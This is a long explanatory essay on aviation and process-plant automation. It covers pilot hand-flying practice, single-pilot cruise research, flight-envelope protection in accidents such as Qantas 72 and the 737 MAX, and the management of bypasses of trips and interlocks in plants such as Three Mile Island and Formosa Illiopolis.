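The simplest remedy is for pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged this in a 2013 safety alert, and its 2022 guidance on managing the flight path again asks airlines to keep pilots proficient in manual flying. Hand flying needs no extra equipment, but it makes the flight less precise and gives both pilots more to do, so it suits quiet conditions. The best evidence for it is the link between recent practice and accuracy, but that link comes from comparing pilots with different jobs, not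 from a trial that gave some of them extra practice.

The type of hand-flying practice matters. Eleven of Casner's 16 pilots at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on. The flight director still calculates what to do and the pilot only follows it, so Casner and colleagues thought this was probably not enough to keep instrument scanning sharp. Hand-flying near an airport also does not prepare pilots for high altitude, where airline pilots do not normally fly by hand.

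Thinking skills can be cheaper to practise. A pilot can work out when to descend before looking at the computer's answer, or follow the route on a chart. Casner and colleagues also recommend computer-based simulators for this. They are less confident that training could make people monitor more actively, because people struggle to pay attention to a machine that seldom fails.

Full simulators let crews practise dangerous situations, but each session takes a crew off the flying schedule and needs an instructor. More sessions may not help if the content is wrong. The pilots in the 2014 German experiment had four simulator events a year, and a quarter of the captains still exceeded the limits. The captains' two most recent sessions had concentrated more on decisions than on handling. The BEA criticised exercises in which pilots know roughly which failure to expect, which leaves out the shock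 of a real failure. Airlines could get more from the same hours by varying the faults and not announcing them.

*Upset training* teaches pilots to prevent and recover from stalls and extreme attitudes. After Flight 447, the BEA recommended regular, compulsory practice in handling stalls by hand, including at high altitude. An FAA rule adopted in 2013 gave US airlines until 2019 to introduce training in full stalls, upset recovery and manual flight with unreliable airspeed. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation agency, added upset training to its standards in 2014 and published a manual on how to teach it.

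The main argument for this training is that it covers the situations in which crews have died. Upsets are so rare that it is hard to show the training prevents accidents. It can also do harm if the simulator or the instruction is wrong. When American Airlines Flight 587 crashed in New York in 2001 after its co-pilot made excessive rudder movements, the NTSB listed the airline's upset training among the contributing factors. Simulators therefore need accurate models of how the aircraft behaves in a stall, which adds to the cost.

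Rotating tasks is another way to give operators practice. Haslbeck and Hoermann suggest letting pilots fly in mixed fleets or move more often between long-haul and short-haul work. This would give long-haul pilots more landings without adding simulator time. But airlines would have to keep pilots qualified on more than one aircraft and draw up more complicated schedules, and pilots might confuse the aircraft. None of these studies tested a rotation scheme, so the support for it is indirect.

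### Keeping a second pilot

A second pilot can catch errors and take over if the first falls ill. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, so that long flights would need fewer pilots. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German research centres to find out whether this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls.

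Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) concluded in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* that flying with one pilot at the controls could not currently be shown to be as safe as flying with two. A human colleague notices a confused or drowsy pilot sooner and more reliably than existing monitoring equipment does. No proposed technology fully replaces cross-checking, in which each pilot looks for the other's mistakes. A pilot alone at the controls also has to wake a colleague before going to the toilet.

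Waking the other pilot does not immediately restore a two-person crew. Earlier research suggests that grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes. The concept tested in the simulator had rest periods of about two and a half hours and barred the woken pilot from acting or joining in decisions for 15 minutes. Most participants found this rule hard to obey in an emergency, especially if the sleeper was the captain. The simulator trials did not show that grogginess harmed performance, but they had few participants. Crews reported difficulty working together again after an interrupted rest.

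EASA adopted the main conclusion and said that cockpit technology would have to develop before it explored the idea further. It plans to evaluate new systems in cockpits with two pilots first. AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) pointed out that the agency had already signalled this in its safety plan that January. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of some of the systems meant to support the lone pilot, so they could not assess how well those systems would work. The finding therefore does not prove that flying alone in the cruise is unsafe.

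Keeping two pilots at the controls means carrying extra crew on long flights, the expense manufacturers hoped to reduce. But Rutten and colleagues did not expect single-pilot cruise to bring an economic benefit unless regulators also relaxed the limits on working hours. The new equipment and training would also cost money.

Flight 447 shows the value and limits of having a second pilot. The co-pilot who was not flying saw the climb and called for a descent, and the BEA judged that the corrections he called for, though imprecise, would have been enough in the short term. But he did not make sure that his colleague carried them out. When he later took control, the other pilot took it back almost at once without saying so. Crews therefore need to practise handing over control as well as flying.

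### How much skill to give up

Airlines can keep their automation and also give pilots more practice at flying manually. Accidents have become much rarer as automation has spread, so the record strongly favours today's automation over the cockpits of the 1970s, and some loss of manual skill might be acceptable. But the total accident rate is little help in deciding how much practice is worthwhile.

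Suppose, with invented figures, that automation cuts ordinary accidents from 10 to 2 per 10 million flights but adds 1 caused by a failed takeover. The total falls from 10 to 3, and a third of the remaining accidents come from failed takeovers. If practice in taking over prevented half of those, the total would fall to 2.5 without losing any of the benefit of automation. Whether the practice is worthwhile depends on its cost and on any accidents that happen during it. Real figures for these quantities are scarce.

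Operators can probably let some skills lapse. McKenney writes in *Maintaining basic skills while managing change* that skills once thought typical of pilots are now thought of as "basic or reversionary", meaning that pilots fall back on them when something fails. None of Casner's pilots practised navigating by radio beacons alone. An airline might accept that if its aircraft carry independent backup computers and a controller can guide a lost crew by radar. People who hand work to AI also have to choose which of their own skills to maintain.

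Giving up a skill is much riskier when operators need it within seconds and nobody else can supply it. One such skill is holding a safe attitude and thrust when the airspeed readings fail, because the autopilot disconnects at that moment. An airline that doesn't want to train pilots for this would need an aircraft that can keep flying safely without those readings.

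## Deciding whose command prevails in an aircraft

Practice in taking over helps only if the aircraft then carries out the pilot's commands. Even an alert, skilled pilot can lack this authority. In October 2008, the captain of Qantas Flight 72 was flying an Airbus A330 by hand when the nose suddenly dropped. He correctly pulled back on the stick at once, but at first this seemed to have no effect. The flight computers were pushing the nose down to prevent a stall, although the aircraft was nowhere near stalling.

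### Hard and soft limits

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. Designers can therefore program the computers to resist or block commands that would take the aircraft outside its *flight envelope*, the range of speeds, attitudes and loads in which it can fly safely.

Airbus uses hard limits. In normal operation, the pilot cannot bank an A320 beyond 67 degrees, load its wings with more than 2.5 times its weight (2.5 g), or raise the angle of attack far enough to stall. Boeing's 777 has soft limits. Beyond 35 degrees of bank, the computers push the control wheel back, but a pilot who pushes harder can bank further. Flying too slowly also takes an increasingly heavy pull on the column.

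Airbus argues that hard limits protect crews who have lost track of the situation or have to manoeuvre quickly. A pilot who suddenly sees a hillside can pull the stick all the way back and climb almost as steeply as the aircraft can, without judging how close it is to stalling. A hard limit rules out some outcomes, but it can give pilots more control in practice, because few could hold an airliner at the edge of a stall by hand.

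Advocates of soft limits argue that designers cannot foresee every emergency, and that damaging the aircraft is sometimes better than losing it. When the captain of Flight 006 pulled his 747SP out of its dive, the load went above 5 g, about twice the design limit. If a computer had held him to 2.5 g, the recovery would have used more height, and he had only 9,500 feet left. But a hard limit on bank would probably have prevented the dive.

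Accident statistics do not show which approach is safer. Airbus's figures show far fewer fatal losses of control in the newest generation of airliners, but that generation includes the Boeing 777 and 787. The figures are therefore evidence for envelope protection in general, though other advantages of newer aircraft may also have contributed to the improvement.

Hard limits also depend on good data. Air France Flight 447 lost its stall protection when its airspeed readings failed. Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026) describes a newer function for aircraft that have lost this protection. It limits how far the nose can rise, which delays a stall if the pilot keeps pulling back on the stick. Airbus lists the function on 20 percent of the A320 fleet and none of the A330s.

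### The Hudson ditching

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549, an A320, hit a flock of geese after taking off from New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The captain landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later, and all 155 people aboard survived.

The NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) credits the captain of US Airways Flight 1549 with starting the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, long before the checklist called for it. This kept the flight computers in their normal mode, which preserved the aircraft's stall protection. He flew the final descent more slowly than he intended, but because of this protection he could pull the stick fully back just above the water without stalling.

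The same protection made the landing harder. Just before touchdown, pilots raise the nose to slow the descent, a manoeuvre called the flare. With the aircraft near a stall, the software weakened the effect of the captain's nose-up commands and, according to the FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*, "inhibited the flare". The aircraft hit the water at about 12.5 feet per second, compared with the 3.5 assumed when regulators certified the design for ditching, and the impact tore open the rear fuselage. The NTSB attributed the hard landing mainly to the low speed and resulting high angle of attack. It recommended that airlines teach Airbus pilots how the protection can affect the aircraft's response in pitch.

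It is hard to say how much the protection helped overall. Without it, the captain might have managed a gentler touchdown, or he might have stalled and dropped into the river. The NTSB's list of the main reasons people survived includes the crew's decisions, the aircraft's overwater equipment, the cabin crew and the nearby rescue boats, but not envelope protection. The ditching is good evidence that a hard limit can give a busy pilot one less thing to judge, but weaker evidence that the limit saved the aircraft.

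### Lufthansa Flight 2904: an aircraft that had not "landed"

Some automation can override a pilot's command by delaying it. On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa Flight 2904, an A320, approached Warsaw in rain. The tower had warned of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, and the crew added speed as their manual required. The wind then shifted behind them, which further increased their speed over the ground. The right wheels touched the wet runway lightly 770 metres from its start, and the left wheels came down nine seconds later.

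The crew needed the spoilers, wing panels that destroy lift and press the wheels onto the runway, and reverse thrust, which directs engine thrust forwards. Either can be catastrophic in flight. In 1991, a thrust reverser deployed on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 climbing away from Bangkok, and all 223 people aboard died. To prevent deployment in flight, the A320 had an interlock that let the spoilers open only if both main landing-gear legs were compressed or the main wheels were turning at 72 knots or more. Reverse thrust required both legs to be compressed.

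For those nine seconds, the aircraft met none of these conditions, and the pilots had no override. The left leg carried no weight, and the wheels on the ground were skidding on the water instead of spinning up. The University of Bielefeld's *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* attributes the delay of about nine seconds in the spoilers and reversers to the light touchdown and the uncompressed left leg. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, crossed an earth bank and burned. The University of Bielefeld records two deaths, the training captain in the right-hand seat and a passenger overcome by smoke.

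Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, warned that nobody can judge the importance of a software effect without numbers. The aircraft covered about 755 metres between the two touchdowns, more than a quarter of the 2,800-metre runway. But it had also landed long and fast with a tailwind, so the interlock was only part of the problem.

*Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) attributed the accident to the crew's decisions and actions after the wind-shear warning. It added that the aircraft's design had limited their use of the brakes and that the manual gave too little information about longer landing distances. The crew could have abandoned the approach. However, they knew when the right wheels had touched down, and the aircraft's logic did not take this into account.

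An override would have let them act on that knowledge, but it would also have let a pilot deploy the reversers in the air by mistake. A better test of whether the aircraft has landed avoids this problem. On later A320s, if the pilot has selected reverse thrust, the spoilers open slightly when one leg is compressed. That reduces lift, which helps the other leg settle and allows full braking.

### Qantas Flight 72: protection against a stall that was not happening

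Three air data units on the A330 measure airspeed, altitude and angle of attack. On Flight 72, cruising at 37,000 feet, one of them began to send brief false values, or spikes, while the other two kept working. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, says that two minutes later the flight computers commanded the aircraft to pitch down in response to spikes in the angle-of-attack data.

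The computers were supposed to filter out such errors. When one unit's angle-of-attack reading suddenly differed from the others, they ignored it and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, an article from a Belgian space-weather centre, explains that two spikes about 1.2 seconds apart got past this filter. The second arrived just as the computers resumed using live data, so they accepted it as valid and moved the elevators, the tail surfaces that control pitch, to lower the nose.

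The captain's stick input soon took effect, but people not wearing seat belts had already hit the ceiling. A second, smaller pitch-down followed less than three minutes after the first. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew were injured, 12 people seriously.

The crew were attentive and flying by hand, and they responded correctly. They could not have prepared for the dive, because nobody had told them that one faulty unit could cause it. The redundancy of having three sensors helps only if the software rejects the faulty one in every pattern of error, and the designers had not foreseen this pattern.

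Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* quotes the ATSB's finding that this failure was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s. The ATSB found similar air data unit faults on two other flights, but neither ended in an upset. Airbus redesigned the algorithm, although investigators never established what had caused the spikes. A single accident without deaths is a weak argument against hard limits, since nobody knows how many stalls those limits prevented over the same period.

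### The 737 MAX

Unlike the A330, Boeing's 737 has mostly conventional flight controls. Its pilots had formal authority over nearly everything but lost effective authority to a single function, the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, mounted further forward and higher than on earlier 737s. At high angles of attack, the engines added lift that tended to raise the nose, so the pull needed on the control column did not increase as steadily as regulations require. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

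In the first design, MCAS worked only at high speed, and only when both the angle of attack and the g-load were high. It could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. According to a 2020 report by the US House Committee on Transportation, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds in 2016 after flight tests. It dropped the g-load condition because g-load is no guide to an approaching stall at those speeds. Moving the stabiliser also has less effect in slower air, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

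These changes had understandable reasons, but together they let one false sensor reading cause a large stabilizer movement. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had given misleading information about MCAS's extension to low speeds to the FAA group that decides on training.

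MCAS could also act repeatedly. It took a little over nine seconds to move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees. A pilot could interrupt and reverse the movement with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but this reset the system, and MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot released the switches if the reading was still high. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped the stabiliser from moving the nose further down. On the MAX, Boeing disabled this function while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to work when a pilot was pulling back.

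In a hypothetical case, MCAS moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees nose-down each time it activates, and the pilot reverses 2 degrees each time. After five rounds, the stabiliser is 2.5 degrees further nose-down than at the start, even though the pilot has responded every time.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's final report says that the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, who trimmed for shorter periods. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. The pilots did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manual.

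#### Why the cutout switches did not save them

Two switches between the pilots' seats disconnected the motor that moved the stabiliser. Boeing relied on these switches in its safety case, assuming that pilots would treat an MCAS failure as a runaway stabiliser, a fault covered by every 737 pilot's emergency procedures, and would begin to react within about four seconds.

In a 2019 report on these assumptions, the NTSB noted that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the stabiliser movement without the other effects of a failed sensor. On the accident flights, the control column shook to warn of a stall, and cockpit displays warned that speed and altitude readings disagreed. The stabiliser also stopped moving whenever the pilots trimmed, which made the problem look less like a runaway stabiliser. Boeing had some warning of the danger. The House committee found that one of its test pilots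 had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

The switches could work. The previous day, the crew of the same Lion Air aircraft had used them to deal with the same fault and reached Jakarta, with help from a third pilot travelling in the cockpit.

The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 had more information, because Boeing had described the failure in a bulletin after the Lion Air crash. On 10 March 2019 they used the cutout switches soon after MCAS's second activation. This turned off the trim motor, but the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down, and they had to move it with a hand wheel. The aircraft was flying very fast with the engines still at take-off thrust, and air loads on the tail made the wheel extremely hard to turn. The crew apparently restored power to use the electric trim. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and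 the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people aboard.

Ethiopia's 2022 final report attributed the accident to MCAS. The NTSB and the BEA agreed that MCAS had started the dive, but objected that the report did not adequately address the crew's handling of thrust and speed. The two explanations are connected because the remedy depended on the aircraft's speed, which the crew had to control while coping with several alarms and an aircraft that kept pitching down.

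Regulators grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the FAA let it fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares the readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and switches off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and the pilot can always overcome it with the control column alone. The manuals now describe MCAS, and the FAA required simulator training for every MAX pilot. These changes address the faulty data, the repeated activations, the excessive authority and the secrecy, so they are much stronger than a better checklist would have been.

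### The 2025 A320 pitch-down

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230, an A320, was cruising at 35,000 feet on autopilot when its nose dropped. The aircraft lost about 100 feet and 22 people had minor injuries, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, reproduced in the independent database NTSB Reports (2025). AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes an earlier NTSB statement that the autopilot corrected the movement after four or five seconds. The upset probably happened as control switched from one elevator and aileron computer (ELAC) to another. The airline traced the fault to the second ELAC and replaced that computer.

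Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025) told airlines to replace the computer's L104 software with the previous version, L103+, before the next flight. The change was urgent because, in the worst case, the elevators could move far enough to overload the airframe. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. Within days, fewer than 100 still needed the change (Airbus, 2025). The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that the change took three hours of work on each of about 550 US aircraft.

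Airbus had introduced L104 as part of Safety Beyond Standard, the programme that extends envelope protection. The software was meant to make the aircraft safer, but it added a new way for the aircraft to pitch down without a command.

The exact cause is still uncertain. A high-energy particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory. SIDC says there was no solar particle storm that day and considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more likely. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, writes that aircraft normally survive such errors because several channels make the same calculation and outvote a faulty one. He suspects that L104 added a function that the other channels did not check, though he calls this a guess. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued in July, keeps the ban on L104 and allows other approved versions besides L103+. It still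 calls the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor".

The upset lasted four or five seconds, which gave the pilots little chance to intervene. The autopilot was holding altitude, as they wanted, while a different computer disturbed it, so this was not a conflict between the pilots and the automation. More manual practice would not have prevented the injuries.

### What a reviewer should ask

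A reviewer should find out which measurements can trigger each automatic action, and what happens if those measurements stick, jump or match at a wrong value. In 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze at similar readings during a climb from Bilbao. The computers rejected the correct third sensor, and stall protection pushed the aircraft into a descent of about 4,000 feet before the crew stopped it. The US Department of Transportation later published a rule requiring elevator aileron computer (ELAC) software that better detects blocked sensors, including several blocked at once.

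The means of cutting off the automation also needs checking. After the Bilbao incident, EASA told crews with this problem to switch off two of the three air data units, which makes the flight computers drop the protection. That works, but no pilot would guess it, and it also removes good data. On the 737 MAX, either of the two switches that cut off MCAS also disabled the pilots' electric trim. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that one of the two switches on earlier 737s stopped only automatic movements and left the pilots their electric trim.

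A cutoff has to let the crew stop the automation before it does serious harm. The reviewer should compare how long that harm takes with how long a slow but competent crew would need to notice, diagnose and stop the problem amid the alarms that the same fault would set off. If the automation is faster, as on Qantas 72, no switch will be enough. The designer has to limit how far the automation can move the controls, or make it check its data before it acts.

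Finally, the crew has to know that the function exists, what triggers it and how it changes the response to their commands. Their knowledge needs checking again after every software change, including one that removes a function. EASA's July 2026 directive gave airlines seven days to amend the flight manuals of the A320s affected by the return to older software.

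## Restricting the override of trips and interlocks in process plants

Designers of refineries, chemical plants and nuclear power stations often make trips and interlocks hard to override, whereas the pilots of the 737 MAX needed an easier way to stop the automation. Most of these plants can stop safely, so a needless trip usually just loses some production, but people can die if operators wrongly cancel a trip.

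Operators may override protection because they are under pressure to keep the plant running, misunderstand its state, or have overridden the same function many times without harm. They rarely do so out of recklessness. Some overrides cancel a protective action that has already started. Others, called *bypasses*, take a protective function out of service for a period, for example so that a technician can test a sensor without shutting down the plant.

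### Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island Unit 2, a nuclear reactor in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down within seconds, but its fuel went on producing heat. A relief valve had opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, so cooling water kept escaping. The operators thought the valve had closed because its light on the panel had gone out, but the light showed only whether the valve was receiving a signal to open.

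About two minutes later, the falling pressure started two emergency pumps, which delivered about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. This was the right response. Within another two and a half minutes, the operators had turned off one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

The operators were acting on their training. No instrument showed the water level in the reactor itself, so they watched the level in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the pressure with a cushion of steam. Instructors had taught them never to let this tank fill up, because they would then lose control of the pressure. But the stuck valve was at the top of the tank, and the level there rose while the reactor was losing water. More than two hours passed before anyone closed a second valve and stopped the leak, and about half the core melted.

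A presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny concluded later that year that the accident would have been a relatively insignificant incident if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. It also found that in 1977, operators at Davis-Besse, a similar reactor in Ohio, had cut off emergency cooling in the same way, without damage. An engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, urged the company to send clear instructions to operators, but it had not done so 13 months later, when the Three Mile Island accident happened.

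Within days of the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told the operators of similar reactors to leave the emergency pumps on for at least 20 minutes, and then until the coolant was at least 50°F below its boiling point, unless the low-pressure pumps had taken over. Operators could still stop the pumps, but they now had to base the decision on a measurement of whether the core had enough cooling.

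### Chernobyl

The first explanation of the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 seemed to make an even stronger case for restricting overrides. The operators had disabled several protective functions and were about to test whether a slowing turbine could briefly power the reactor's pumps. Soviet experts blamed the accident on the operators' rule violations. An advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found this plausible in 1986 but revised its view in a 1992 report known as INSAG-7.

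Operators at Chernobyl could bypass some automatic shutdowns by connecting jumper wires to accessible terminals, and the procedures sometimes allowed it. The table gives the revised findings on the three functions that the operators were accused of improperly disabling.

| Protective function | Did the rules allow operators to disable it? | Effect on the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency core cooling | Yes, with the chief engineer's approval, which they had | None |
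| Trip on low water in the steam drums | Yes, and a trip at a lower level stayed active | None |
| Trip when both turbines stop | Yes, and at low power the rules required it | At most a short delay |

The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International puts that delay at 39 seconds. The turbine trip would probably not have saved the reactor, because shutting the reactor down was dangerous. Each control rod had a length of graphite below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a fully raised rod began to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the channel, which at first sped up the reaction there. The operators had raised almost all the rods, so the emergency shutdown may have destroyed the reactor. Engineers had found this effect at another plant in 1983. The chief engineering organisation announced that it would restrict how far operators could raise the rods, but it never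 did.

The operators did break one important rule by letting the reactivity margin, roughly the number of control rods' worth of absorption still in the core, fall below the minimum of 15. But they thought the limit was meant to keep the power evenly distributed, and did not know that a low margin made the reactor unstable. The computer that calculated the margin took 10 to 15 minutes and was about 50 metres from the control desk. The protection system did not use the margin.

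The Chernobyl reactor ran at half power for about 11 hours with its emergency cooling blocked, and the IAEA group thought that disabling protection had been treated "rather lightly", both in the procedures and by the operators. But the bypasses made little difference to the accident, so Chernobyl is weak evidence that bypassing trips is dangerous. It is better evidence that the designers had left out a restriction the plant needed. An interlock that stopped operators from raising nearly all the rods might have prevented the accident.

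### Three explosions at American plants

Bypasses mattered much more in three accidents that the US Chemical Safety Board investigated at chemical and sterilisation plants. The board's *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007) covers the worst of them, which killed five workers at the Formosa Plastics factory in Illiopolis, Illinois.

On 23 April 2004, an operator there was cleaning a reactor, one of the pressurised vessels in which the factory made PVC. He went to the lower floor to drain the cleaning water. The board concluded that he probably went to the wrong reactor, which occupied the same position in a different group of four. Its bottom valve would not open because an interlock held it shut at pressures above 10 psi, and the pressure inside was about 70 psi. He seems to have thought the valve was faulty. He disconnected its air hoses and attached an emergency hose that opened it despite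 the interlock. Flammable vinyl chloride poured out and exploded within about five minutes.

The factory's previous owner, Borden Chemical, had provided the hose so that operators could bypass the interlock quickly in an emergency. If a reaction ran out of control, they might have to relieve the pressure by connecting the reactor to an empty one, and the interlock would stop them from opening the valve. A supervisor had to authorise the hose's use but did not have to watch, and no indicator showed that anyone had used it. The operators upstairs probably thought some equipment had failed. They stayed to vent the reactor and were still working at its controls when the vapour ignited.

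The layout made the mistake easier. The operator would have had to climb the stairs to find out which reactor was running, because staff on the lower floor did not normally carry radios. Formosa had also abolished the post of group leader, an experienced worker in each area who knew when a bypass was appropriate.

In 1992, Borden's hazard review recommended a supervisor's key for the hose system. In February 2004, another operator used the hose on a running reactor without permission. Managers set a deadline of 1 April to redesign the bypass, but they could not agree on a design, and the explosion happened three weeks after the deadline.

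A narrower interlock might have still allowed emergency transfers. Emptying a reactor into the floor drains required opening the bottom valve and a drain valve, while an emergency transfer used the bottom valve and a different second valve. The designers could perhaps have let the bottom valve open under pressure only when the drain valve was shut. That would have prevented the mistake in April but not the one in February, when the operator sent the contents to another tank.

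Staff at the Sterigenics plant in Ontario, California, misunderstood why a safety step existed. The plant sterilised medical products with ethylene oxide, a toxic gas that can burn in air at any concentration above 2.6 percent. After each cycle, the control system pumped gas out of the chamber, then flushed it several times with nitrogen or air. On 19 August 2004, technicians looking into a fault ran a test cycle without products. They were eager to return the chamber to service and asked the maintenance supervisor whether they could skip the flushing.

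The Chemical Safety Board (2006) found that the supervisor and the technicians thought flushing removed only the gas that products had absorbed, so an empty chamber would not need it. But the first evacuation removes only 55 to 60 percent of the gas. The supervisor gave a technician the password, and the technician skipped the flushing and opened the door slightly. About 50 pounds of gas began to flow towards a pollution-control device with an open flame. The explosion blew off both chamber doors, each weighing more than 4,000 pounds. Nobody happened to be near the chamber, so only four people were hurt, all with minor injuries, but the damage disrupted operations for nine months, according to *CSB Issues Final Report in 2004 Explosion at Sterigenics International Facility* (2006).

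The password did not protect the plant because the person who held it shared the technicians' mistake. The plant also had no instrument to measure how much gas remained in the chamber. In *Sterigenics Ethylene Oxide Explosion*, the Chemical Safety Board recommends that people with such passwords have enough process experience and training to make these decisions safely.

Habit played a larger part at the Bayer CropScience plant in Institute, West Virginia. One vessel there destroyed leftover methomyl, an insecticide, by heating it in solvent. Operators were supposed to fill the vessel with clean solvent and heat it to about 135°C before adding any methomyl, which would then break down as it arrived. In a cooler vessel, methomyl could build up and then decompose all at once. An interlock blocked the feed until the vessel was hot enough.

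During a restart on 28 August 2008, the control-room operators bypassed this interlock. The Chemical Safety Board found that some of them were used to bypassing it, although the new control system required a password they were not supposed to have. Programmers had also left a bypass on a second interlock, which should have blocked the feed until liquid was circulating in the vessel.

Pressure to produce and a mistaken belief about the state of the plant added to the danger. Stocks of methomyl were running low, equipment kept malfunctioning, and the operators were still learning the new control system. The methomyl had stayed dissolved, so the operators found no crystals in a centrifuge and concluded that the unit had not made any yet. The liquid entering the vessel contained up to 40 percent methomyl instead of the usual 22. Laboratory samples had shown abnormally high concentrations, but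 the staff had not looked at the results. That night the vessel exploded and killed two workers whom the control room had sent to check for a blocked vent. The authorities advised more than 40,000 people to stay indoors.

Operators at the plant also controlled the level in the same vessel by hand, because the automatic flow was so slow that the outlet pipe clogged. Nobody had updated the written procedure. Operators who have to depart from the procedure to get the equipment to work may stop noticing which departures are dangerous.

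### Managing a bypass

IEC 61511 (second edition, 2016), the main international standard for systems that trip process plants, permits bypasses under strict conditions. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which regulates offshore oil and gas in the United States, lets operators bypass a safety device only for start-up, maintenance or testing, and requires them to take as few devices out of service as possible.

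Designers should first decide whether to allow a bypass. A bypass is easiest to justify when technicians have to test or repair the protective function while the plant runs. If operators want one because the function trips too often, the plant should fix the function. A bypass for emergencies, like Formosa's hose, needs its own hazard analysis. The Chemical Safety Board argued that an interlock with such an easy and untraceable bypass would probably not count as an independent layer of protection, so the factory would have needed another safeguard.

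Somebody then has to authorise each override. A CDC safety leaflet tells workers in sterilisation plants to get management approval before they change interlocks, but the technicians at Sterigenics had their supervisor's approval. According to IChemE, managers at Chernobyl sent their test plan to the government regulator three months in advance and took the lack of a reply as consent. Approval is a better safeguard if the approver understands the hazard, is not responsible for the production schedule, and checks the plant instead of relying on the request.

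Keys and passwords make this check harder to skip, but they cannot replace it. By 2005, Formosa's plant in Delaware City had put two locks on each reactor's bottom valve. The cleaning operator held one key and the control-room operator the other. In May that year, the control-room operator handed over the second key without leaving the control room, and the cleaning operator unlocked the wrong reactor.

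The authorisation should also set a time limit. IEC 61511 requires plants to define how long a function may stay in bypass while the process runs. After the Illiopolis explosion, Formosa's other PVC plants began re-evaluating every bypass after 24 hours. The system should warn operators before the time runs out, because automatically restoring the function while a technician still has the sensor disconnected could trip the plant.

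While a trip or interlock is bypassed, the plant needs other protection against the same hazard, known as compensating measures. It might use a second sensor, run at lower pressure, or assign someone to watch the measurement and shut the process down by hand. American offshore rules require staff to monitor the bypassed function until it is back in service. A person is an adequate substitute only if they can notice the problem and act in time, and the plant has to test this.

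Everyone who relies on the function also has to be able to see when it is off. At Illiopolis, a toggle switch disabled the gas detectors, and the only sign was the position of the switch. Bayer had a similar problem with an analyser meant to detect methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. The analyser had been out of order since May 2008, but on the night of the explosion the staff in the company's emergency centre did not know this and assumed it would sound an alarm if the gas escaped.

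A log should record who bypassed the function, why, for how long and what was used in its place. The incoming shift needs this information. At Bayer, the night shift did not tell the day shift that it had started feeding the vessel. Logs can also show that operators keep bypassing the same function, which usually means that something needs repair. Because operators may not log informal bypasses, the control system should record bypasses automatically where it can.

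Finally, someone has to restore the function and test it. At Illiopolis, workers used wooden blocks to keep the fire-suppression water off during maintenance, and nothing ensured that they removed the blocks afterwards. Bayer restarted its unit before engineers had checked all the controls, with the programmers' bypass still in place. Because turning a switch back to normal does not prove that the function works, the test should run from the sensor to the valve where possible, and a second person should confirm the result.

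### How much protection a bypass removes

*Probability of failure on demand* is the chance that a protective function does not work when the plant needs it. Suppose, with invented figures, that this probability is 0.01 for a high-pressure trip, and that the plant bypasses the trip for 1 percent of the year, or about 88 hours. During those hours the trip is certain to fail. If dangerous pressures are equally likely at any time, the overall probability is

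0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0199

The trip is therefore about twice as likely to fail as it was designed to be. To limit the increase to 10%, the plant could bypass the trip for only about nine hours a year.

Bypasses do proportionally more harm to more reliable safety functions. If the original probability of failure were 0.001, the same 88 hours of bypass would raise it to about 0.011, eleven times as high. The plant might have spent heavily on that reliability and then lost most of it through its maintenance habits.

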